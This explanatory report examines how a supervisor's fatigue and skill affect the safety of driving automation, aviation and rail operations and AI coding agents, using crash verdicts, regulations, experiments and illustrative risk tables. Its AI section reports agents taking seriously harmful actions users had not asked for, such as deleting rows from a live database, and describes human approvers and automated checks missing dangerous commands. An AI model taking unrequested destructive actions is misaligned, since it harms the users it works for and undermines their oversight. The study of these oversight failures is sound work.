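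Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding, not watching the road, and pressing the accelerator, which overrides the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence more than supported it.

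Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. In July the Chamber's coalition of business groups urged the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it expands product liability law by creating a duty to fit non-standard features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed. If it isn't, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

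The business groups' argument has some merit. A carmaker in 2019 had no official US standard for driver monitoring to follow, and a jury that knows how a crash happened can always think of a feature that might have prevented it. But the argument weakens as monitoring becomes standard equipment, and it doesn't help a company whose system detects that the driver is looking away and keeps running anyway.

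Whether a requirement on the driver's state shifts blame depends largely on who has to enforce it. If the car must check the driver and respond, as under China's GB/T 45312, a crash by an inattentive driver also raises the question of why the automation was still on. The driver may still be partly responsible, as McGee was.

Enforcement also creates records that can be used against the driver or the manufacturer. A log of ignored warnings would count against a driver, while the San Antonio log, in which Ford's monitor rated the driver attentive, could count against Ford. At present the manufacturer largely controls this evidence. Investigators needed Ford's help to decrypt the monitor's data, and the module that should have recorded the automation's status in San Antonio had saved nothing from the crash. The NTSB wants every new Level 2 car to record when the automation was on, when drivers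 were prevented from turning it on, and which warnings it gave. Drivers would also need access to those records to challenge a claim that they had ignored a warning.

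## When the driver is unfit, should the system do less, do more or stop?

A driving system normally hands control back to the driver when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. Doing so is dangerous if the driver is falling asleep, but if the system carries on as before, no competent person is supervising it.

When the driver is unfit, the system should usually brake earlier and correct its lane position more readily, but it should not start manoeuvres that need a supervisor. If the driver no longer responds, it should stop the car. Tiredness alone rarely justifies stopping in a traffic lane, because doing so is so dangerous.

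### Authority and protection

*Authority* here means the manoeuvres a system may start on the assumption that a competent person is supervising, such as overtaking a lorry. *Protection* means the functions that prevent harm when the driver fails to act, such as emergency braking, lane support and a controlled stop.

The driver's state affects the two in opposite ways. As before, let $m(h)$ be the probability that a driver in state $h$ fails to correct an error. An optional manoeuvre is worthwhile only if its benefit $B$ exceeds the harm it can be expected to cause:

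$$B > p\,m(h)\,S,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the manoeuvre goes wrong and $S$ is the severity of the result. A protective intervention is worthwhile if

$$m(h)\,L > F,$$

where $L$ is the harm it prevents when the driver does nothing, and $F$ is the expected harm from intervening unnecessarily. As the driver gets sleepier, $m(h)$ rises, so fewer manoeuvres pass the first test and more interventions pass the second. Overtaking a lorry may save a minute, which is not worth much extra risk.

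A lane change can count as either authority or protection, depending on its purpose. For example, the Level 2 draft from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology bars changing lanes to overtake while the car is warning the driver, but allows changing lanes to reach the hard shoulder once the driver has ignored the warnings.

Lane centring is harder to classify. It keeps a drowsy driver from drifting off the road, but it also needs supervision and makes it easier to continue a trip that should end. A reasonable compromise is to keep it on only until the car reaches somewhere safe to stop.

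### Why a warning may not be enough

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare warning a driver who has failed to brake with braking automatically. Automatic braking works if the computer correctly detects both the danger and the driver's inaction. A warning also needs the driver to respond. Suppose the computer gets both judgments right 90% of the time. If an alert driver responds to 80% of warnings and a drowsy one to 40%, warnings prevent 72% of crashes for the first and 36% for the second. Automatic braking prevents 90% for both. (These percentages are illustrative.)

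Needless automatic braking can cause a rear-end crash, while a needless warning is mostly an annoyance. Inagaki and Sheridan also report simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning. Drivers may therefore accept extra protection more easily than a lockout.

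### What Euro NCAP rewards

Most of the points that Euro NCAP awards for handling a drowsy driver are for protection. A car can earn half a point for warning the driver and another 1.5 for changing how its safety systems behave:

- For a drowsy driver, the forward collision warning or emergency braking must come at least 200 milliseconds earlier than for an attentive one, and lane support must become more sensitive.
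- For a driver in a microsleep or asleep, the car may instead use adaptive cruise control and lane centring together, which is the opposite of withdrawing.
- For an unresponsive driver, an emergency function must start within five seconds of the start of a distinct warning phase. It slows the car to a stop, or to below 10 km/h, while keeping its distance from traffic ahead.

At 120 km/h, a car travels less than seven metres in 200 milliseconds. In Zhang and colleagues' review, closed eyes added 1.19 seconds to average takeover time, about six times as long as those 200 milliseconds. A car that only just meets the minimum requirement therefore compensates for little of a sleepy driver's delay.

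Drivers can't return the safety systems to normal sensitivity themselves. The extra sensitivity lasts until the journey ends or the monitor establishes that the driver is no longer impaired, which also lets the car correct a false detection. This seems a fair way to handle an unreliable detector, since an alert driver who triggers a false alarm can keep driving, with earlier braking for a while.

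### How dangerous is an automatic stop?

The Chinese draft's stopping function normally limits braking to 4 m/s² when the car stops in its own lane. At that limit, stopping from 120 km/h takes at least eight seconds and 139 metres. The car may change lanes only if this reduces the risk to its occupants and other road users and it can finish the change before it stops. In one test, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle that stays in its blind spot throughout the manoeuvre.

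The easiest stop to build is often not the safest. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) treats stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane as the two simplest types of minimal risk manoeuvre. But under most regulations and guidance, a vehicle should stop in as safe a place as possible, according to Highways News' *CCAV and BSI issue new guidance on safe stopping of automated vehicles*.

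Direct evidence on automatic stops is scarce. *Rear-End Collision Risk Analysis for Autonomous Driving* (2023) models a human driver approaching an automated car that stops in its lane. It found few earlier studies of human drivers hitting automated cars from behind.

Breakdowns on English motorways are a useful substitute, because some of these motorways have no hard shoulder. *Drivers ‘twice as likely to die on smart motorways’*, published by the campaign site Smart Motorways Kill, reproduces a letter in which the Transport Secretary gave the rate of deaths and serious injuries in collisions with stopped vehicles. The rate was 0.19 per 100 million vehicle miles on motorways without a hard shoulder and 0.09 on conventional ones. A witness told the UK Parliament that motorways without a hard shoulder had 62 live-lane breakdowns per mile per year, compared with 16 on conventional motorways.

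These figures allow a rough estimate of the danger of a single stop:

1. The Independent reports about nine deaths and serious injuries a year in these collisions on motorways without a hard shoulder. At 0.19 per 100 million vehicle miles, that implies about 4.7 billion vehicle miles of traffic a year.
2. According to National Highways' *Road Safety Performance Overview*, 277 miles of such motorway carried 11.8 billion vehicle miles in 2024, or about 43 million for each mile of road. At that density, the traffic in the first step would fill about 110 miles of road.
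3. With 62 live-lane breakdowns per mile, those 110 miles would have about 6,800 a year, so there would be roughly one death or serious injury for every 750.

The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) reports 12.9 deaths and serious injuries per billion vehicle miles on motorways. By this estimate, stopping once in a live lane is about as dangerous as 100,000 miles of ordinary motorway driving.

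The estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude. It combines figures from different years, and some of the collisions may have involved vehicles that had not broken down or were not in a live lane. A broken-down car may also block the lane for much longer than one whose driver wakes up and moves off. But even a tenth of the estimated risk would equal the risk of 10,000 miles of ordinary driving. A tired driver who was 100 times as dangerous as normal and drove 20 miles to a service area would add the risk of only 2,000 miles.

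The RAC, a British motoring organisation quoted in Which?'s *Smart motorways*, calls the hard shoulder "by no means a safe location", though far safer than a live lane. National Highways found that motorways without a hard shoulder had lower rates of death and serious injury than conventional motorways in 2017–2021, but a higher risk of collisions with stopped vehicles.

### Four responses compared

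Suppose a monitor reports that the driver is falling asleep 20 miles from the next service area. The car could respond in four ways:

- *Warn and continue*: suggest a break but leave the automation unchanged.
- *Withdraw*: switch off the automation, so that the driver steers and controls the speed.
- *Restrict*: stay in the lane at a lower speed, brake earlier, start no optional manoeuvres and direct the driver to the service area.
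- *Stop*: bring the car to a halt as soon as possible.

The table gives deaths and serious injuries per 100,000 alarms on a motorway. All the figures are illustrative, though the one for stopping in a live lane is close to the estimate above. The last two columns assume that 27% of alarms are correct by day and 82% at four in the morning, as in the earlier drowsiness example.

| Response | Driver falling asleep | Driver alert (false alarm) | 27% of alarms correct | 82% of alarms correct |
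|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn and continue | 300 | 0 | 81 | 246 |
| Withdraw | 1,000 | 0 | 270 | 820 |
| Restrict | 100 | 5 | 31 | 83 |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Stop in a live lane | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |

If $q$ is the share of alarms that are correct, the expected harm of each response is

$$q \times \text{harm if falling asleep} + (1-q) \times \text{harm if alert}.$$

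By day, restricting does the least harm. At four in the morning, stopping on the hard shoulder does less harm because fewer of the stops are unnecessary. Restricting and stopping do equal harm when about 37% of alarms are correct. If fewer than about 2% were correct, a warning alone would be best, since restricting would mostly slow down alert drivers in fast traffic. On a motorway without a hard shoulder, restricting is better than stopping at both times of day.

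The result changes again on ordinary main roads. National Highways recorded 17.65 injury collisions per 100 million vehicle miles on single-carriageway A-roads in 2020–2024, compared with 4.68 on conventional motorways. If continuing is therefore about four times as dangerous, restricting causes 123 deaths and serious injuries by day and 332 at four in the morning. Stopping in the lane would still cause 130 if it were as dangerous as on a motorway, so it would be slightly worse than restricting by day and much better at night. However, stopping just beyond a blind bend could be much more dangerous.

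Withdrawing is the worst response in every column except the one for false alarms, because of the table's assumption that a driver who is falling asleep drives much worse without help. For a driver who is only slightly tired, withdrawing could be better than a warning, because taking the wheel might keep the driver awake.

#### Using the warning as a second test

At the first alarm, the car can limit what it does, warn the driver and wait for an answer before deciding whether to stop. Suppose 95% of alert drivers respond to the warning, but only half of those who are falling asleep. By day, 27% of all drivers who trigger an alarm are falling asleep, compared with 79% of those who then don't respond. If the driver doesn't respond, stopping on the hard shoulder therefore becomes clearly the best choice.

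Using the table's figures, stopping in a live lane still looks worse than restricting, but a driver who ignores repeated warnings is probably in a worse state than the table assumes. A live-lane stop would be justified if continuing with such a driver would cause more than about 160 deaths and serious injuries per 100,000 cases, rather than the 100 the table assumes. This is a good reason to reserve such stops for unresponsive drivers, as both Euro NCAP and the Chinese draft do.

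### Would more protection encourage tired people to drive?

A driver who knows that the car will steer through a microsleep may set off when they would otherwise have stayed at home. No study seems to have measured how often this happens, but manufacturers can encourage it. MobileSyrup (2025) reports that Tesla drivers have seen the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD," which invites them to hand more control to Full Self-Driving (FSD) just when they are unfit to supervise it. The drowsiness alert described in Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning* suggests stopping to rest instead, but it works only when self-driving is off.

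The objection holds only if the extra trips cause more harm than restricting prevents. In the table, when the driver is falling asleep, restricting causes a third as much harm as a warning, so the number of such trips would have to more than triple for total harm to rise.

Few people would plan a journey around an emergency stop on a motorway, but some might rely on automation to get them home. Tired people would therefore probably be much less tempted to drive by a system that stops the car than by one that completes the trip.

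A lockout could deter the drivers who are still tempted, but its timing should depend on what they did. A driver who was using a phone can put it down and drive, so it is reasonable to withdraw the automation at once. A sleepy driver can't recover that way, yet the lockout in the Chinese draft could leave a driver who keeps nodding off steering by hand. The draft does also require the car to have emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance.

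When the driver is sleepy, it would be better to keep the restricted automation on until the car is safely parked, then lock the automation for long enough for the driver to rest. This would discourage people from setting off tired without taking away help while they are on the road. It would be a weak deterrent for people who don't realise how tired they are, and unfair to those whose faces the camera misreads, so drivers would need a way to challenge a lockout. A locked-out driver could also set off again manually, so emergency braking and lane support should stay on throughout.

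## How do aviation and rail make fatigue and skill conditions of operation?

Airlines and railways mostly control an operator's state before a trip starts, through rosters, qualifications and staffing, and measure little during the trip. An airline pilot must be within legal limits on working hours and hold a current qualification for the aircraft type, and a second pilot covers much of what those checks miss. Many train drivers work alone, so their trains check every minute or so that the driver still responds.

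### Limits on working hours

American passenger airlines follow Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations. It limits a pilot's *flight duty period*, which runs from reporting for work until the aircraft parks after the last flight. The limit is shorter for duties that start at night, when the body clock makes people sleepy, and for days with many flights. These are some of the limits for a two-pilot crew used to the local time:

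| Start of duty | Longest duty, one flight | Longest duty, four flights | Most time flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | 9 h | 9 h | 8 h |
| 06:30 | 13 h | 12 h | 9 h |
| 08:00 | 14 h | 13 h | 9 h |
| 17:30 | 12 h | 11 h | 9 h |

A pilot who reports at 06:30 for four flights must finish by 18:30. Suppose the airline plans a 17:45 finish, but a storm delays the last departure and pushes the finish to 19:15. The captain and the airline may extend a duty by up to two hours for an unforeseen delay, so the flight can still depart. The pilot then can't have another extension of more than 30 minutes until after 30 consecutive hours off. If the airline releases the pilot at 19:45, the next duty can't start before 05:45, because the pilot must first have 10 hours off, with a chance of eight hours' uninterrupted sleep.

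The calculation would be the same if the pilot had been up all night with a sick child, so Part 117 also requires pilots to affirm before each flight that they are fit for duty. An airline may not assign a duty to a pilot who is too tired, and the pilot may not accept it.

Self-declaration seems to work badly. The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 7,200 pilots for the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots. 76% reported having a microsleep on duty in the previous month. More than half admitted to flying when they should have declared themselves unfit, and half feared consequences from management if they declared themselves unfit. Pilots with a grievance about fatigue were probably more likely to answer, and ECA campaigns for tougher rules. But even half the reported rate would mean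 that microsleeps are common among pilots whose rosters are presumably legal.

### Fatigue risk management

Fixed limits can be too strict for one route and too lax for another. An airline that wants to exceed them can ask its regulator to approve a *fatigue risk management system*, which relies on evidence instead of a fixed limit. The airline typically predicts alertness with a model of sleep and the body clock, then tests the prediction on real flights with sleep diaries, wrist-worn activity monitors and short reaction tests. In the United States, it must show that operating under the system is at least as safe as following the limit it replaces. The airline then keeps collecting pilots' fatigue reports and changes the roster if they reveal a problem.

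These data describe a route and its usual crews, so they can show that most pilots are alert when they land in Singapore, but not whether a particular captain is alert on a given flight.

The system also depends on pilots reporting fatigue and on airlines acting on the reports. In the ECA survey, only about a third of pilots routinely reported being too tired to fly, and 11% said their reports had led to safety improvements. About 40% of pilots at Spanish airlines said they regularly flew while fatigued, compared with 10% at British ones, although Britain kept the EU's limits on hours when it left. If those figures are even roughly right, how an airline applies the limits matters a great deal. In its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks national authorities to check that airlines' processes for managing fatigue work in practice.

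### Type ratings, recent experience and checks

Airline pilots must qualify for the specific kind of aircraft they fly. They need a *type rating*, which covers one model or a group of closely related ones and requires training and a test. European type ratings last a year, and airlines also check their pilots in a simulator about every six months, including on emergencies they may never meet in service. Under both European and American rules, an airline pilot must also have made three takeoffs and three landings in the past 90 days.

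The 90-day rule is a rough measure, but recent practice seems to be the right thing to count. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

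The thinking that manual flight requires may fade more than hand control. Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even though many rarely practised them. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who had stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew kept these cognitive skills better. Counting landings would not reveal that difference, so the simulator checks are probably the more valuable condition.

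### Trains that ask for a response

Railways have the best-established real-time check on an operator. The older version is the *dead man's switch*, a handle or pedal that the driver must keep pressed. If the driver lets go, the train brakes. But an unconscious driver can keep it pressed. This happened in 2003 at Waterfall in Australia, where a driver had a heart attack and the train derailed on a curve, killing seven people.

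A *vigilance device* instead requires repeated responses:

1. A timer runs while the train moves. On many trains, using a control such as the throttle resets it.
2. If the timer runs out, a light or buzzer prompts the driver to press a button.
3. If the driver doesn't respond within several seconds, the train brakes automatically.

American rules for locomotives set the timer by speed. At $v$ miles per hour, the interval in seconds is roughly

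$$T = \frac{2400}{v}.$$

At 60 mph this gives 40 seconds. The train covers two-thirds of a mile between resets at any speed, so the rule effectively limits how far it can travel without a response from the driver.

But a response doesn't prove that the driver is paying attention. Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, cite research by Oman and Liu showing that drivers can come to respond automatically, which makes the device less effective. Suppose, for illustration, that a barely awake driver answers 90% of prompts by habit. If each response is independent, the chance of answering ten in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so at 60 mph the driver could well go nearly seven minutes without triggering the brakes. An irregular prompt, or one that requires a small decision, should be harder to answer by habit, but it would also distract an alert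 driver more. Roelen and colleagues also report muscle and joint problems among operators from repeated pressing.

### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

Aircraft makers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Two-pilot crews already do something similar in "controlled rest", but for at most 45 minutes. The proposed single-pilot periods would last two hours or more. EASA commissioned a study of whether such flights could be as safe as those with two pilots on duty throughout. The researchers reviewed the literature, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

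#### Detecting a pilot who can't fly

When only one pilot is awake, the aircraft must detect if that pilot becomes incapacitated, wake the other and keep flying safely in the meantime. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) sets the standard at what a colleague in the next seat achieves. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds.

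No existing method met that standard for every kind of incapacity:

- Electrodes that record the heart or brain are too intrusive for pilots to accept.
- Cameras that track the eyes can fail for the same reasons as in cars, such as sunglasses.
- Boeing already sells a monitor that alerts the crew when nobody has touched certain controls for a set time. During the cruise, however, a healthy pilot may have nothing to touch for long periods. When 28 pilots tried a similar Airbus device, their inputs alone weren't enough to detect fatigue reliably.
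- Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment, that would mean an average delay of seven and a half minutes, five times the colleague's average. Cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Zon and Roelen suggest that timely detection may require a prompt like the railway's. It would carry the same risk that people respond automatically.

Roelen and colleagues also propose a reliability target. They class a failure to detect incapacitation as "major", which under aircraft certification rules means that it may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If $\lambda$ is how often a pilot becomes impaired per flight hour, and $m$ is the share of cases that the monitor misses, one way to read the target is

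$$\lambda m \le 10^{-5}.$$

For sudden and complete medical incapacity, their upper estimate of $\lambda$ for pilots aged 55 to 64 is about $10^{-6}$, so the target would be met even if the monitor missed every case. (A regulator might reasonably set a stricter target for an aircraft with no conscious pilot at the controls.)

Subtle impairment, including fatigue, is far more common. The 6,300 pilots in their survey reported noticing it in a colleague an average of about once every 435 flight hours. At that rate, the monitor would have to catch at least 99.6% of cases. The pilots answered from memory, and a few extreme answers inflate the average, but even at a tenth of that rate the monitor would have to catch about 96%. The EU approves car drowsiness warnings that catch just over 40%.

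#### What happened in the simulators

In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot segment, and several pilots thought they had had microsleeps. They also reported boredom throughout. Resting one pilot may therefore tire the other, much as supervising a self-driving car makes drivers sleepier. The 80% figure is uncertain because the experiment had few participants.

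In the A350 experiment, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes, so waking the second pilot doesn't provide help quickly. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping person may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask before losing useful consciousness.

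The lone pilot is supposed to wake the other if the situation becomes too demanding. Zon and Roelen could not give detailed criteria for when to do so, partly because the decision depends on the lone pilot's physical and mental state. Under this concept, that state is a condition for continuing to fly alone, but the pilot who has to judge it may be exhausted.

#### The conclusion and what followed

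Zon and Roelen concluded in June 2025 that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. This is weaker than a finding that the concept is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the team details of several planned systems, so it couldn't assess how well those systems would compensate for the missing pilot. But the manufacturers want to remove a safeguard that already works, so it is reasonable to expect them to provide the evidence.

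*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had already moved the decision back from 2027. EASA now plans to prove "smart cockpit" technology, including monitors for pilot alertness and incapacitation, in normal two-pilot flights first. This order is sensible because the other pilot can catch what the monitor misses and point out when it is wrong. None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's 2026 safety plan concerns reduced crews.

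*Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 statement from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), announces that the federation has joined the pilots' campaign against the proposals, which some airlines support. ECA argues that the proposals are meant to extend the limits on flight time by giving pilots longer rest on board. Assuming those limits would stay the same, Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit. This makes ECA's suspicion plausible, though it doesn't prove what the manufacturers intend.

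### What transfers to people without an employer or roster?

Private pilots are aviation's closest equivalent. American rules set no duty limits for their ordinary personal flights, and no employer keeps a roster, so they must judge their own fatigue. They still have to meet skill conditions, which are stricter when someone else shares the risk. All of them need a licence and a review with an instructor every two years. To carry passengers, they must also meet the same 90-day rule as airline pilots, so a pilot who hasn't flown for six months may fly alone but not with a friend.

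Duty limits therefore transfer poorly to cars and AI assistants, which can count the hours someone has used them but not how long that person has been awake or working elsewhere. Self-declaration needs no employer, but it has the same weakness as in airlines, since people often won't admit they are tired if they expect to lose something by it.

Recent experience transfers better to AI systems, because a system can easily record it. Qualifications are harder, because someone independent must test people and check that they keep to the conditions. For over forty years, American exemptions let pilots with extra training fly certain two-pilot Cessna jets alone. FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended the practice in September, citing safety concerns and widespread non-compliance. Users who click through a training course at home are unlikely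 to comply better than these licensed jet pilots did.

A manufacturer can see patterns across many users, so it could borrow the method of fatigue risk management. If it found, for example, that supervision deteriorates after two hours or late at night, it could restrict the system at those times. Like an airline's data on a route, these patterns would improve the general limits but would not show whether a particular user is fit to supervise.

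The vigilance device needs only a person and a machine, so it is the easiest to copy. But it works on a train because the signalling system keeps other trains away, which usually makes braking safe. A car that stops in a lane of moving traffic has no such protection, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

The second pilot is the hardest of aviation's safeguards to replace. Roelen and colleagues note that a standard method for assessing pilots' medical risk assumes that a second pilot reduces the danger from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000. Airlines can tolerate weak checks on fatigue partly because a colleague is usually awake in the next seat. A person supervising an AI system alone has no such backup, so adopting aviation's rules on hours and qualifications would give that person much less protection than an airline crew has.

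## What does a person's state change when they use a general-purpose AI assistant?

A user's state affects how many harmful actions they let through, how well they recognise a wrong answer and, for some people, how much harm a conversation can do. A tired user is less likely than a tired driver to run out of time, because an AI assistant usually waits for them. Being fresh is not enough to prevent mistakes, since most people in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session.

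### Approver, reader and person at risk

A user can have three roles. An *approver* permits or refuses the actions proposed by an agent (an assistant that can act by itself, for example by running commands or sending emails). A *reader* asks a question and relies on the answer. A *person at risk* is someone the exchange itself may harm, such as a user in a suicidal crisis. Someone in severe distress who asks an assistant about their debts and then lets it move their savings has all three roles within minutes.

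*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also classifies agents by what the user does, using five levels from operator to observer. Like the SAE levels, these describe who does which part of the work, so they suit approvers better than people who only read an answer or might be harmed by it.

| | Time to respond | Can the harm be undone? | Chance to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Seconds | Not after a crash | Almost none |
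| Approver | Unlimited, if the agent waits for permission | Usually, but a few actions are permanent | Good, because the proposed action is on the screen |
| Reader | Usually minutes or days | Depends on what the reader does with the answer | Good for people who know the subject |
| Person at risk | From minutes to months | Sometimes not | Poor, because distress can impair judgement |

Unlike a takeover request, an approval request has no deadline, so an approver who takes ten minutes to read a command only delays the task by ten minutes. But the approver's state still affects how likely they are to miss an error. If the user lets the agent run without asking, the time to intervene is limited again, because the agent may delete a folder before anyone has read the command.

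Most actions leave room for correction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and it often labelled them as involving a human when none was involved. It also classified each action in isolation, so it could have missed a series of harmless-looking steps that together did permanent damage.

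### What approvers let through

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were harmful.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they can be critical when deciding what to build. But they have more reason to disagree with a plan than with a routine command, because a plan involves taste and priorities.

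The experiment with paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

These testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but they knew somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for *auto mode*, in which an automated check replaces most approval requests. Still, even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would miss about 59%.

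#### A day with 200 requests

Suppose that an agent makes 200 approval requests a day and 1% of them are harmful. If the user catches a share $c$ of the harmful ones, the number missed each day is

$$200 \times 0.01 \times (1 - c).$$

The number of requests and the 1% are illustrative. The last four rows of the table use catch rates from Anthropic's experiment.

| Who checks | Share caught | Missed per day |
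|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 80% | 0.4 |
| The same user, tired or distracted | 40% | 1.2 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 1.7 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 1.7 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 1.9 |
| Automated check | 89% | 0.2 |

A careful user who becomes distracted misses three times as many harmful requests. The testers also got much worse at catching them during a session, but their misses rose by only about 14% because they had caught so few to begin with. Requiring an approver to be alert before the agent acts is therefore worthwhile only if alert approvers catch a large share of harmful requests. If even fresh users catch only one in six, asking them fewer and clearer questions would help more.

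Carefully reviewing 200 requests a day, at 30 seconds each, would take an hour and 40 minutes. If 0.8% of the requests were for irreversible actions, a user who reviewed only those would read fewer than two a day, though the agent would have to identify them correctly.

#### A human behind the automated check

In the experiment, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

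Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model did the grading. Users choose their own mode, so people who approve actions by hand may be doing different work from those who use auto mode.

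Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. The agent goes back to asking for approval if the check blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. The person then gets the cases that the automation couldn't settle, after a long period with little to do. Bainbridge criticised this arrangement in industrial plants. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

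#### Supervision changes with experience

New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

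This differs from the field trials of partial automation, in which many drivers simply became less attentive. But interrupting the agent doesn't always mean catching a harmful action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention.

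Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. A rule about the approver's state would have no effect in those sessions unless it also limited what users could switch off.

Human involvement also seems lowest in the most complex work. Anthropic found signs of it in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who comes back after a 45-minute turn is inspecting finished work and can no longer prevent an irreversible step taken during it.

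#### Fatigue or habit?

The fall from 17% to 5% during a session looks like the vigilance decrement, but it doesn't show that tired people approve more dangerous commands. Anthropic counted the requests a tester had seen and didn't record the time of day or the hours since they last slept. Someone who answers 50 harmless requests in half an hour may start clicking by habit while wide awake.

The cause matters because a night's sleep should help a tired approver, but a habit may come back within minutes of the next session. A better experiment would test the same people both rested and short of sleep, with the same number of earlier requests each time. Estimates from drivers are a poor substitute, because reading a command is a different task from watching a road.

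### Can readers tell which answers are wrong?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that answers from three language models were right. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer, usually with an explanation. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users normally don't see.

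They measured discrimination, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution. If $C$ is the confidence that somebody places in an answer, the measure is

$$\text{AUC} = P(C_{\text{right answer}} > C_{\text{wrong answer}})$$

for a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models had useful information about their own errors, but their explanations didn't convey it.

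Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. Disagreeing with the model didn't make them more accurate. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old now. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects. Someone with a search engine and an easier question would do better.

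One remedy is for the assistant to express doubt when its internal confidence is low. In a simulation based on participants' ratings, matching the wording to the model's confidence improved both calibration and discrimination. But this remedy has limits. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of models' confidence on realistic factual questions, and most fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on the same scale. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by having it decline to answer would mean withholding more than half of its correct answers.

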